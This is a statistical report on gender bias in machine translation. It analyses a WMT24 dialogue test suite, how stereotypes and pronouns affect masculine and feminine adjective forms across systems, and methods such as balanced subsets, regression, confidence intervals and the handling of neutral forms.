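Dawkins and colleagues note that the most affected systems include some that prefer feminine forms when there is no adverb, and describe this feminine default as unstable. ONLINE-A is a counterexample, since it used feminine forms 98% of the time in Czech and barely changed with the adverb. A simpler explanation is that CUNI-MH and ONLINE-W used feminine forms closer to half the time, so their rates could rise or fall.

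The suite has no sentences such as "he said gently", so it doesn't test whether an adverb would outweigh a pronoun. Only the character and speaker templates are useful for that question.

### Secretaries and judges

The next table gives both measures for six of the Spanish systems. The first three columns of figures are for characters of unknown gender, and the last three are for characters whose gender a pronoun indicates.

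| System | Masculine share, masculine description | Masculine share, feminine description | Difference | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 61% | 39 points | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| CommandR-plus | 99% | 60% | 39 points | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 94% | 64% | 30 points | 100% | 97% | 2 points |
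| GPT-4 | 100% | 73% | 27 points | 99% | 53% | 46 points |
| ONLINE-W | 94% | 82% | 12 points | 99% | 41% | 57 points |
| ONLINE-G | 95% | 96% | −1 point | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When a character's gender was unknown, the systems used feminine forms almost only if the character had a feminine description. Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama3-70B never used a feminine form for a character with a masculine description. Even for characters described as pretty nurses or chaste secretaries, all 16 Spanish systems chose masculine forms more often than feminine ones.

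The defaults also varied with the kind of text. ONLINE-A used feminine forms for 98% of the courageous Czech speakers, but masculine forms for 86% of the Czech characters with masculine descriptions and 78% of those with feminine ones. It makes little sense to report a single default for such a system without saying which sentences it comes from.

When a pronoun showed the person's gender and agreed with the description, the Spanish systems were right at least 91% of the time. When the pronoun contradicted the description, accuracy ranged from 41% to almost 100%. ONLINE-W had the lowest accuracy. For a "he" who was a chaste secretary, or a "she" who was a handsome analyst, it used the form that fitted the description more often than the one that fitted the pronoun.

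The test suite has 176 pro-stereotypical and 176 anti-stereotypical adjectives, and perhaps 100 of each remain in Spanish after removing neutral forms. With so few adjectives, a gap of four or five points could easily be chance, so the gaps for CommandR-plus and Unbabel-Tower70B may not really differ from each other or from zero. The gaps for GPT-4 and ONLINE-W are too large to be chance.

### Two people in conversation

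The remaining passages contain no stereotypes. In each, two people talk, and one uses an adjective to describe the other or themselves. In the ambiguous cases, the adjective describes a narrator, "I", who is talking to a man or a woman. The other person's gender doesn't indicate the narrator's, but many systems chose the adjective's form as if it did. Some tended to give the two people opposite genders, and others the same gender.

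In the next table, a negative difference or gap means a tendency towards opposite genders, and a positive one means a tendency towards matching genders. All figures are for Spanish.

| System | Narrator masculine, talking to a man | Narrator masculine, talking to a woman | Difference | Accuracy, same gender | Accuracy, opposite genders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 58% | 93% | −35 points | 92% | 100% | −7 points |
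| CommandR-plus | 24% | 57% | −34 points | 80% | 99% | −19 points |
| Llama3-70B | 89% | 94% | −4 points | 81% | 98% | −17 points |
| ONLINE-G | 93% | 70% | 23 points | 83% | 62% | 20 points |
| IKUN | 74% | 27% | 47 points | 84% | 84% | 0 points |

In the paper's appendix, the caption below the full Spanish shares reverses the signs of the differences, describing strongly positive ones as the opposite-gender effect. The shorter list of the most affected systems in the main text gives the correct direction, in which a negative difference means opposite genders. The shares confirm this, since Claude 3.5 has a negative difference and wrote fewer masculine forms for people talking to a man.

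The effects in Czech were larger still. NVIDIA-NeMo made 97% of narrators masculine when they talked to a man and 36% when they talked to a woman. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, making 50% masculine when they talked to a man and 97% when they talked to a woman. ONLINE-A favoured matching genders in Spanish but opposite genders in Czech, where it chose the correct gender for 93% of people in mixed pairs and only 56% of people in same-gender pairs.

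CommandR-plus got a fifth of the adjectives wrong on same-gender pairs. This is odd because, if two men are talking, every gendered word in the English passage is masculine. A translator could get every adjective right by copying the gender of any pronoun, without working out who was speaking.

Dawkins and colleagues trace the errors to two features of the passages. First, the adjective sometimes comes before the text has introduced the person it describes, as in "I think you're stubborn," he said, followed in the next sentence by "He laughed back". When the system chooses a form, the only gender information available is that the speaker is a man, and a system with an opposite-gender tendency writes *terca*. Second, the other man later describes himself with another adjective, and the system often makes that feminine too, apparently for consistency with its earlier mistake.

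This is a convincing account of the opposite-gender errors, which are slightly excusable because a reader could just about take "He laughed back" to mean the same man, leaving the listener's gender unknown. The same-gender tendency may come from matching each adjective to the nearest gendered pronoun, rather than from an assumption about couples or conversations. A system that does this will write *terco* for "I think you're stubborn," he said, whether the listener is a man or a woman. It will be right about same-gender pairs and wrong about many mixed ones, so its failure to distinguish "you" from "I" will look like a preference for matching genders.

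Some of the figures fit this explanation. When the passage gave only one person's gender, ONLINE-A, ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and TranssionMT were each right about 73% of the time in Spanish. A system that got every "I" right and guessed at every "you" would score about 75%. The four systems were also at least 99% accurate on the anti-stereotypical secretaries and analysts, where the adjective always describes the speaker, so they could use a pronoun when it was in the right place.

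One likely cause is that some systems translate one sentence at a time, so they can't use a "she" in the next sentence. Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report that 17 of the 28 WMT24 systems whose developers described their approach worked with whole paragraphs at least some of the time. The anonymous commercial systems may or may not be among the rest.

### Is the effect the same in both conditions?

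The remark that the effect is typically the same holds up reasonably well for the Spanish averages. The mean difference between masculine and feminine descriptions was 18 points when the gender was unknown, and the mean accuracy gap was 15 points when a pronoun made it clear. The two averages were 22 and 9 points in Czech and 13 and 2 in Icelandic, so a clear pronoun removed more of the effect in those languages.

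The remark is a poor guide to individual systems. The correlation between the two character effects is 0.31 across the 16 Spanish systems, 0.38 in Czech and 0.09 in Icelandic. These figures are rough, because with 16 systems a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7. Some systems also seem to be closely related, since ONLINE-B and TranssionMT have nearly identical results in much of the Spanish data. Without ONLINE-W, the Spanish correlation would be 0.48, which would still leave most of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other.

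A cutoff of 15 points divides the Spanish systems as follows:

| | Accuracy gap above 15 points | Accuracy gap of 15 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference above 15 points when gender is unknown** | Aya23, Claude 3.5, GPT-4, IKUN | CommandR-plus, IOL-Research, Llama3-70B, Unbabel-Tower70B |
| **Difference of 15 points or less when gender is unknown** | Dubformer, ONLINE-W | IKUN-C, MSLC, ONLINE-A, ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G, TranssionMT |

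CommandR-plus or Unbabel-Tower70B could translate a biography of a male nurse with little risk of gender errors, provided the text has enough pronouns to show his gender. Both models would fall back on gender stereotypes in job advertisements or anonymous interviews, where the person's gender is unknown. Translations of either kind of text by the 2024 versions of GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 would need checking.

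On ambiguous sentences, ONLINE-W looks like an ordinary system with a masculine default and a mild stereotype. Testing only those sentences would not show that it also chooses genders that contradict the pronouns.

A system in the bottom right of the table can still perform poorly. ONLINE-G follows no stereotypes here, but it made about 95% of characters masculine regardless of how they were described, and it often misidentified who "you" referred to. When a conversation gave one person's gender, MSLC was right only 61% of the time, while guessing would score 50%.

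The cutoff is arbitrary, and at 10 points Dubformer and ONLINE-W would both move up a row, but the overall pattern would change little. With a cutoff of 15 points, 26 of the 50 combinations of system and language had a stereotype effect when the gender was unknown, and only 7 of these also had an accuracy gap above 15 points. At 10 points the numbers are 33 and 16. So a system that follows stereotypes when there is no pronoun quite often stops doing so when there is one. The link is much stronger in the other direction. Of the 9 combinations with an accuracy gap above 15 points, 7 also had a large effect when the gender was unknown, so a system that follows stereotypes despite a pronoun usually follows them without one too.

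The results also do not carry over from one language to another. In Czech, ONLINE-W had a difference of 37 points when the gender was unknown and an accuracy gap of 1 point, the reverse of its pattern in Spanish.

The speaker pairs give a somewhat better match, with correlations between the two conditions of 0.54 in Spanish, 0.78 in Czech and 0.39 in Icelandic. But IKUN had the strongest same-gender tendency of any Spanish system when the narrator's gender was unknown, and none when both genders were known. Llama3-70B had almost no such tendency when the gender was unknown, probably because it made about nine in ten narrators masculine, but it lost 17 points of accuracy on same-gender pairs when both genders were known.

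When a clear pronoun is present, GPT-4's stereotype effect grows from 27 points to 46, and ONLINE-W's grows from 12 to 57. The two-number model in the previous section can't explain these increases. In that model, the accuracy gap is the stereotype difference multiplied by the share of cues that the system ignores, so it can never be larger than the stereotype difference.

Under that model, a system follows pronouns equally often for every job, but these two systems probably don't. GPT-4 wrote the masculine for 73% of characters with feminine descriptions when the pronoun was "they". Presumably "he" wouldn't make the masculine less likely, so GPT-4 should have been right about at least 73% of the men with those descriptions. But its accuracy averaged only 53% across all anti-stereotypical items, so it must have been right about at most 33% of the women with masculine descriptions. Yet it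 was right about at least 98% of women with feminine descriptions, since its pro-stereotypical accuracy was 99%.

The same calculation for ONLINE-W gives at least 97% for women with feminine descriptions and under 1% for women with masculine ones. If that is right, ONLINE-W abandoned its masculine default when "she" referred to a pretty nurse, but almost never when "she" referred to a strong doctor. This difference wasn't visible in the ambiguous sentences, because with "they" ONLINE-W defaulted to the masculine for both.

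Another possible explanation is that the two sets of sentences aren't well matched. Five-sixths of the ambiguous character adjectives come from conversations in which both people speak, and the suite has no version of these with "he" and "she". A system may also treat "they" as plural, fail to link it to the secretary and default to the masculine, which would make its stereotypes look weaker than they are. A result from ONLINE-W gives some support to this, because its Spanish adverb effect was 42 points in sentences with "I" and no "they".

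Splitting the character accuracies by gender would help decide between these explanations. Dawkins and colleagues report only the combined figures, but they have released the label for every translated adjective, so another researcher could calculate the split. The cleanest comparison would use only the sentences that differ in "he", "she" or "they", such as the one about the secretary. The team selected the same sentences for their 2025 work on neutral forms.

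### Later tests

These figures describe systems from 2024, and most of the developers have since replaced them. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, for example, are several generations old. The figures still show how far the two measures can diverge, but they are too old to help anyone choose a system now.

Nobody seems to have repeated the suite on newer systems. The 2025 paper by Dawkins and colleagues analyses the same translations again. The WMT 2025 proceedings include six papers on test suites, and the October 2026 programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight, but none of them reports a new run of the dialogues. One of the 2026 papers, by Yusuf Öztop, examines occupations and the male default in translation from Turkish to English, using the older design of starting from a genderless language.

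The closest successor is the set of product reviews in *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025). Forty systems translated the reviews into Russian and 35 into Serbian. Of the translations with a clear gender, 68% in Russian and 70% in Serbian were masculine, and no system favoured the feminine overall. The masculine default was still common a year later. But only 15 of the 1,000 English reviews state the writer's gender, so the set can't measure accuracy or show whether the 2025 systems had become better at following a pronoun.

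## Balanced subsets and the confounds they remove

If a system uses more feminine forms for a nurse than for a doctor, the job is the likely cause only if the sentences about the two are otherwise alike. If the sentences also contain different kinds of adjectives, the adjectives could produce the same difference. The adjectives would then be a confound, a feature that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result just as well. The usual remedy is a balanced subset, a selection of test items in which the chosen features occur equally often in every condition.

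### How the mix alone creates a gap

Suppose a system uses feminine forms for 40% of adjectives about appearance and 10% of adjectives about character. It does this whether a person speaks suavely or gently, so the adverb has no effect. But the test designer happened to use different adjectives with the two adverbs:

| | Appearance adjectives | Character adjectives | Feminine forms |
|---|---|---|---|
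| "gently" | 80 | 20 | 32 + 2 = 34% |
| "suavely" | 20 | 80 | 8 + 8 = 16% |
| Either adverb, equal mix | 50 | 50 | 20 + 5 = 25% |

The unbalanced test shows an 18-point effect of an adverb that does nothing.

The same can happen with accuracy. A system might be right about 95% of men and 60% of women, regardless of their jobs. If the pro-stereotypical items describe 80 men and 20 women, its accuracy on them is 88%. If the anti-stereotypical items describe 20 men and 80 women, its accuracy on those is 67%. ΔS is then 21 points, even though the system doesn't follow stereotypes. With equal numbers of men and women in each set, it scores 77.5% on both.

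In both examples,

false gap = difference in the mix × difference in the rates

The mix differs by 60 percentage points, so the false gaps are 0.6 × 30 = 18 and 0.6 × 35 = 21 points. A test designer can't control a system's rates and often doesn't know them in advance, but making the mixes equal removes the false gap whatever the rates are.

### The dialogue suite's rule

Dawkins and colleagues labelled each of their 350 adjectives by type (appearance or character), sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and gender stereotype. They calculated shares and accuracies on subsets balanced by type and sentiment, and left out adjectives that carry a gender stereotype. Where a template has both a speaker and a listener, they balanced those roles too.

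The sentences with adverbs hardly need balancing, because each of the 130 adjectives appears with every adverb. The sentences about secretaries and judges need it because their "he" and "she" versions may contain different adjectives. According to the paper's appendix, the adjectives were sampled for each template. The pronoun is part of the template.

There is a good reason to balance type and sentiment together. Sólmundsdóttir (2022), in *Mean Machine Translations*, found that translations into Icelandic tended to use masculine forms for good personality traits and feminine forms for bad ones, but that the pattern reversed for appearance. Suppose a system has these rates:

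| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 10% feminine | 30% feminine |
| Appearance | 40% feminine | 20% feminine |

A condition with 50 positive character adjectives and 50 negative appearance adjectives would have 15% feminine forms. One with 50 negative character adjectives and 50 positive appearance adjectives would have 35%. Both conditions are half appearance and half positive, so each feature is balanced separately, but they would still show a false gap of 20 points. Only equal numbers in all four cells of the table would remove it.

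The paper doesn't state whether the suite's subsets are balanced in this stronger sense, how large they are, how the team drew them, or what happened to adjectives with neutral sentiment.

The published figures allow a partial guess at how the subsets were drawn. All 50 anti-stereotypical accuracies are multiples of 1/6,000, to within rounding. For example, CommandR-plus's 0.950167 in Spanish is 5,701/6,000. The suite has only 176 anti-stereotypical adjectives, so the accuracies can't come from a simple count. Averaging 100 random draws of 60 adjectives would produce this pattern, but so would some other procedures. Other researchers can still build their own subsets from the released labels.

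### Neutral forms can upset the balance

A balanced list of English sentences can still leave an unbalanced set of translations to count, because the suite's measures exclude translations that are neither masculine nor feminine. If a system uses neutral forms more often for some adjectives, those adjectives make up a smaller share of the translations counted.

Imagine two systems that both use feminine forms for 40% of the appearance adjectives and 10% of the character adjectives to which they give a gender. Each translates 100 adjectives of each type:

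| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance adjectives left after removing neutral forms | 80 | 40 |
| Character adjectives left | 40 | 80 |
| Feminine forms | 32 + 4 | 16 + 8 |
| Feminine share | 30% | 20% |

The systems choose between masculine and feminine in the same way, but system A looks more inclined to use feminine forms. The same problem affects a comparison within one system if, say, it uses more neutral forms for people who speak gently.

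Balancing after removing the neutral forms solves this. Dawkins and colleagues may well have done so, because the anti-stereotypical accuracies all fit the same denominator even though systems must differ in how many neutral forms they use. But each system is then scored on a different set of adjectives. A strict comparison would keep only the adjectives that all 16 systems translated with a gendered form, and there might be few of those.

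### Reweighting and minimal pairs

Balancing a test by discarding items wastes data. The "gently" condition above has 80 appearance and 20 character adjectives, so an equal mix would have 20 of each and require discarding 60 appearance adjectives.

Reweighting keeps all of them. A researcher calculates the feminine share separately for each type, here 40% and 10%, and averages the two to get 25%. This gives each character adjective four times the weight of an appearance adjective. The estimate is also more precise, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 4.3 points, compared with 6.4 after discarding. Averaging many random balanced draws gives nearly the same result as reweighting, so if the suite's figures are such averages, they use more of the data than a single balanced subset would.

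Neither method works when a cell is empty. If a system gives neutral forms to every negative appearance adjective, that cell has no rate to average. A cell with two or three items is almost as bad, because reweighting magnifies any chance variation in them.

Minimal pairs avoid confounds because the two sentences differ only in "he" and "she", so they match on every other feature, including any that nobody thought to label. But someone has to write the pairs, and if either translation is gender-neutral, both sentences drop out of a comparison of masculine and feminine forms.

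Pairs also need a different calculation of chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference in score on each item when two models answer the same questions. The same formula applies to two versions of a sentence:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Two models usually get the same questions wrong, so the covariance between their scores is positive and pairing makes the comparison more precise. When the pair is a "he" sentence and a "she" sentence, the covariance can be negative, which makes the comparison less precise. For example, a system that ignores the pronoun gets exactly one sentence in each pair right, so success on one goes with failure on the other. In Italian, Llama 2 got the gender right for 80.8% of men and 23.3% of women. If the two results were independent, it would have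 got both sentences right in 18.8% of pairs, but it did so in only 13.1%. The correct standard error for its gap between men and women is therefore about 16% larger than one calculated without the pairing.

### Reading a regression table

Regression estimates the effect of several features at once, without requiring equal numbers of each. Dawkins and colleagues use it to compare the influence of adverbs and character descriptions with that of the adjectives themselves. The outcome has two values, feminine and masculine, and the coefficients add up on a scale of log odds:

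log(P / (1 − P)) = intercept + the coefficients of all features present

Here P is the chance of a feminine form. The next table gives their results for ONLINE-W's Spanish translations of the adverb sentences. The last two columns convert each coefficient into an odds multiplier and into the chance of a feminine form when only that feature is present.

| Feature | Coefficient | p-value | Odds multiplied by | Chance of feminine |
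|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intercept) | −1.73 | < 0.001 | – | 15% |
| Adjective has a masculine stereotype | −0.89 | 0.016 | 0.41 | 7% |
| Adjective has a feminine stereotype | 1.96 | < 0.001 | 7.1 | 56% |
| Adjective is negative | −0.44 | 0.036 | 0.64 | 10% |
| Adjective is about appearance | 0.63 | 0.003 | 1.9 | 25% |
| Masculine adverb | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 10% |
| Feminine adverb | 1.61 | < 0.001 | 5.0 | 47% |

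The intercept is for a positive character adjective with no stereotype and no adverb. ONLINE-W makes such adjectives feminine 15% of the time, so it defaults to the masculine. A masculine stereotype in the adjective lowers the feminine rate to 7%, and a feminine stereotype raises it to 56%, the largest effect in the table. Negative adjectives are somewhat less likely to be feminine and adjectives about appearance somewhat more likely, so both features would be confounds in an unbalanced test.

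A feminine adverb such as "gently" multiplies the odds of a feminine form by five. The masculine adverb's coefficient has the expected sign, but its p-value is 0.20, so an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about one time in five if the adverb had no effect.

The balanced shares give a different impression of the masculine adverb. They can be compared with the regression by averaging its predictions over the four combinations of type and sentiment:

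| ONLINE-W, Spanish | No adverb | Masculine adverb | Feminine adverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine share, balanced subsets | 26% | 8% | 50% |
| Feminine share, predicted by the regression | 17% | 12% | 49% |

The two methods agree closely on the effect of a feminine adverb, but adding a masculine adverb lowers the feminine share by 18 points in the balanced subsets and only 5 in the regression. There are at most 130 sentences without an adverb, so some of this difference could be chance. The regression also includes the stereotyped adjectives that the subsets leave out, and it assumes that an adverb shifts the log odds equally for every adjective. Neither method alone is enough to conclude much about the masculine adverb.

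That assumption of equal shifts is the main weakness of these regressions. They have one coefficient for sentiment, so they can't represent the reversal that Sólmundsdóttir found between personality and appearance. In the Icelandic adverb sentences, the coefficient for negative adjectives is close to zero for IKUN and not significant for GPT-4. Sentiment may have no effect on these systems, or it may have opposite effects for the two types of adjective that cancel out.

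A very strong effect can also have a high p-value and be mistaken for no effect. In the Czech regression on pairs of speakers, CUNI-GA's coefficient for a person who really is a man is −27, with a p-value of 0.92. The system probably used the same form every time for some combination of features, so no finite coefficient fits, and the resulting very large standard error makes the p-value high.

Regression can test explanations that a simple comparison can't, such as that systems repeat an earlier gender mistake to stay consistent. The Spanish regression by Dawkins and colleagues supports this explanation for Llama3-70B, which was much more likely to use a masculine form if it had already used one for the same person. For CommandR-plus, neither of the coefficients measuring consistency differs significantly from zero.

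### When the composition of a test changes the conclusion

The effect of balancing depends on the measure. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies. They tested it on the original data, in which over 90% of nurses are women, and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in every profession. For each profession, they calculated how much better the classifier did on women than on men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in that profession in the training data. For recall, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. For precision, it went from 0.71 to −0.80 when they balanced the test data by repeating items, and to −0.89 when they discarded items instead.

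An invented example shows how the sign can change. The classifier here finds 90% of the women who are nurses and 70% of the men, and it mistakes other women for nurses ten times as often as other men:

| | Original mix | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Women nurses labelled "nurse" | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| Men nurses labelled "nurse" | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Other women labelled "nurse" | 100 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 |
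| Other men labelled "nurse" | 10 of 5,000 | 10 of 5,000 |
| Precision for women | 89% | 47% |
| Precision for men | 88% | 88% |

The classifier and its recall are the same in both columns. Precision for women falls because the balanced test has far fewer women nurses, so mistakes make up a larger share of the cases classified as women. Because F1 includes precision, a ΔG based on F1 also depends on the numbers of men and women in the test, unlike separate accuracies for men and women.

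Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced tests for measuring bias in a model. That seems right for studying what the model has learned, but a recruiter who wants to know how often the label "nurse" is correct for real applicants needs the original mix. Results can also depend on how the test is balanced. Sufficiency, another of their measures, tests whether a predicted profession is equally reliable for women and men. Its bias score was 1.94 on the original test, 0.74 when they balanced it by repeating items, and 9.15 when they balanced it by discarding items. Noise from the smaller test may explain some of the increase.

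Winogender, which became part of WinoMT, has an uneven mix of pronoun forms. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) counted 89 templates with subject pronouns such as "he", 27 with possessives such as "his" and only 4 with object pronouns such as "him". They wrote a new version with 120 templates for each form. All nine systems they tested scored lower on it than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points.

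They also fixed other faults in the sentences, so the new mix of pronoun forms can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Reweighting their results gives a rough estimate of its share. FLAN-T5-xl was right about 94.3% of subject pronouns, 89.3% of possessives and 81.9% of object pronouns. Its average is 92.8% when the forms are weighted in Winogender's proportions and 88.5% when they are weighted equally. That fall of about 4 points is half of the model's total drop. For the larger FLAN-T5-xxl, the mix accounts for about two-thirds. Every template appears with each set of pronouns, so the old mix didn't contain more "he" than "she". But Gautam and colleagues found that bias could differ between "him" and "his", so the amount of bias a test measures depends on which forms it contains.

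Small changes of wording can alter how systems rank on bias. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, added harmless phrases to Winogender, such as "who just returned from the beach". SpanBERT was less biased than a small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences and more biased on some of the altered ones. In another test, built from about two million sentence pairs that reuse a limited list of occupations, they repeatedly drew a random tenth of the occupations. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their ranking depended on the draw.

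Removing a suspected confound doesn't always change the result. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 language models on pairs of English sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as fair on a pair if it gave neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Then they removed every pair containing a word that occurs disproportionately near "he" or "she" in a large collection of training text. This cut the WinoBias benchmark from 1,586 pairs to 409, but no model's fairness score rose by more than about 6 points. Models were still fair on only a small minority of the pairs, and the larger models' remaining preferences were mostly for "he".

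This surprised Belem and colleagues, who expected models to have no preference once the gendered words were gone. But their filter compares how often a word appears near each pronoun, adjusted for how common that pronoun is overall. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a word that passes the filter perfectly still appears near "he" twice as often, and a model that had learned the text faithfully would prefer "he". In this report's terms, the filter removes stereotype cues but leaves the default. This can't be the whole explanation, because several models preferred "she" in new sentences that the team generated for the study.

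These experiments used models that are now old, but newer studies outside translation still find that composition matters. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, a November 2026 study of language models, is a milder example. It reports the same intervention on a mixed set of 36 questions, a skewed set of 100 and a balanced set of 80. The main result was not significant on any of them. But on the skewed set, the model refused only two questions before the intervention, so there were almost no refusals to reduce.

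### What balancing leaves out

Balancing controls only for the features a researcher chooses. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) took four collections of photographs used to test models for gender bias and sampled equal numbers of women and men from each. A simple classifier could still guess the person's gender correctly 71–81% of the time from a list of the objects in the picture. Hiding just 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20% (from 5 points to 4 or 6, for example), which is large for an edit unrelated to the person.

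Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can balance every such feature, and recommend reporting how much a score moves when irrelevant features change. For translation, this would mean rewording the test sentences and publishing the range of results. This is easy to do with template sentences and would be more informative than reporting a score more precisely.

A balanced figure also describes an artificial mix of adjectives. The system in the opening example has a feminine share of 25% when half of the adjectives are about appearance, but its share would be 13% in a novel where only a tenth are. Publishing the rate for each type of adjective as well as the balanced average would let readers weight the rates by the proportions in their own texts.

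Leaving out stereotyped adjectives has a similar drawback. It keeps words like "pretty" from distorting the effect of an adverb or a job, but people use such words, and a feminine stereotype in the adjective had the largest coefficient in ONLINE-W's table. The suite's balanced shares therefore miss one way a system's translations can follow stereotypes.

### How much could be chance?

Even a perfectly balanced test contains a limited number of items, and another set of equally good items would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should include the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a share p based on n independent items, the textbook version is

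p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

ONLINE-W's anti-stereotypical accuracy in Spanish was 41%. If about 100 adjectives remained after removing neutral forms, the interval is 32% to 51%.

The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For Unbabel-Tower70B's 97% it gives 93.7% to 100.3%, which is impossible at the top, and for a system with no errors it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is

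(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the interval is the value p would have after adding about four imaginary items, half of them correct. For 97 correct out of 100, the interval is 91.5% to 99.0%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared these methods in simulations. With fewer than 50 items and a high success rate, the textbook interval often included the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. The Wilson interval still included it close to 95% of the time. Miller recommends the textbook method for language model tests in general, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The objection is persuasive for gender accuracy because the balanced subsets are small and the good systems score close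 to 100%.

**Several adjectives from one passage** are not independent observations. In the suite's conversations between stereotyped characters, 880 passages contain 3,520 adjectives, four in each. If a system decides that the secretary is a woman, it will probably make both of her adjectives feminine, so the second adds little information. Anglin uses a standard correction called the design effect:

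design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

effective sample size = n / design effect

B is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With B = 4, a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 2.5, so the 3,520 adjectives carry about as much information as 1,408 independent ones. If all four adjectives in a group always had the same gender, the total would be equivalent to only 880. Miller found that a similar correction roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

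The correlation can also be negative. A system that always gives the two characters opposite genders produces two masculine and two feminine forms in every passage, so its masculine share is always 50%. A confidence interval that treats the adjectives as independent would then be too wide.

Passages can also share features. The sentences that settle a character's gender have one adjective each, but they all come from 22 pairs of characters, such as the chaste secretary and the handsome analyst. Whether to treat each pair as a group depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision should follow from how a study sampled its items or designed its experiment. A claim about only these 22 pairs needs no adjustment for pairs, but a claim about stereotyped characters in general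 does, because the pairs are a small sample of the descriptions the team could have written.

The roughly 100 adjectives are spread over 22 pairs. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 within pairs, the effective sample size is 49. This widens ONLINE-W's interval from 32–51% to about 28–55%, still far below its 98.5% on pro-stereotypical items.

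## Neutral wording and "unknown" answers

Most of the figures so far leave out neutral forms and count only masculine and feminine ones. But a system can often give a neutral answer, either a translation that doesn't mark the person's gender or, in question answering, the reply "unknown". How a study counts these answers can change its results as much as the choice of system does.

### Two denominators

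Suppose a system translates 100 sentences about people of unknown gender and produces 30 masculine, 10 feminine and 60 neutral forms. Masculine forms make up 75% of the gendered outputs (30 / 40) but 30% of all outputs (30 / 100).

The 75% is the masculine share of gendered forms only, so it can exaggerate how much bias readers encounter. A system with 3 masculine forms, 1 feminine form and 96 neutral ones would also score 75%, even though only 4 of its 100 forms mark gender.

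The 30% describes what readers encounter, but it depends heavily on vocabulary. Some languages have more adjectives that are the same for men and women, and a system translating into them will have a lower masculine share without being any fairer. GPT-4's translations of the 130 "I think I'm courageous" sentences without an adverb, which Dawkins and colleagues published in full in 2025, show the problem:

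| GPT-4 | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Masculine share of gendered forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% | 2% | 29% | 97% |
| Czech | 82% | 5% | 13% | 94% |

(These shares cover all 130 adjectives, so they differ a little from the balanced figures given earlier.)

GPT-4 produces a much higher share of masculine forms in Czech than in Spanish when all outputs are counted, but a slightly higher share in Spanish when only gendered forms are counted. The simplest solution is to publish the masculine, feminine and neutral shares, from which readers can calculate either figure.

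### Accuracy with neutral outputs

Neutral forms cause a similar problem when the text settles a person's gender. If a is the accuracy among gendered forms and n is the neutral share, counting neutral forms as errors gives

accuracy = (1 − n) × a

About 39% of the Spanish translations in the dialogue suite were neutral, so a system that never misgendered anyone would still score only about 61%.

Whether neutral forms count as errors also affects the measured gap between men and women. Suppose a system never uses a wrong form, but uses neutral forms for 20% of men and 50% of women. It would score 80% on men and 50% on women if neutral forms count as errors, and 100% on both if they are left out. The 30-point gap involves no misgendering, but it does reflect that the translations omit women's gender more often than men's. Reporting the share of neutral forms separately for men and women would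 show this difference without treating it as an error.

Unreadable outputs should be treated separately, because a form isn't necessarily neutral just because a program can't identify it. The Italian WinoMT study counted them as errors, which lowered Llama 2's accuracy on men from about 89% to 81%.

### Five kinds of neutral translation

Dawkins and colleagues wanted to know whether systems use neutral forms because a person's gender is unknown or simply because a neutral word came up. They reanalysed the 2024 dialogue translations, which cover 17,966 English adjectives and 21 systems working into Spanish, Czech or Icelandic, and found five kinds of neutral translation:

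| Kind | Spanish, "fit" | Czech, "nonsensical" | Icelandic, "cautious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective with one form for men and women | *fuerte* | *absurdní* | *varkár* |
| Neuter ending | – | *nesmyslné* | *varkárt* |
| Noun phrase or other part of speech | *en forma* | *nemám smysl* | *á varðbergi* |
| English word copied | *fit* | *nonsensical* | *cautious* |
| Both endings, or a new one | *musculos(o/a)* | *nesmysln(ý/á)* | *huglítil(l)* |

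Some of these wordings are better translations than others. *En forma* ("in shape") is ordinary Spanish. Neuter endings in Czech and Icelandic don't usually apply to people, and copying the English word leaves it untranslated. Double endings such as *o/a* give both the masculine and feminine forms, so they aren't fully neutral, as Dawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Only the Dubformer system went beyond double endings, writing "@" in place of the Spanish vowel.

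The researchers then compared sentences that differ only in whether the person's gender is known. They measured two changes:

ΔM = masculine share when unknown − masculine share when known

ΔN = neutral share when unknown − neutral share when known

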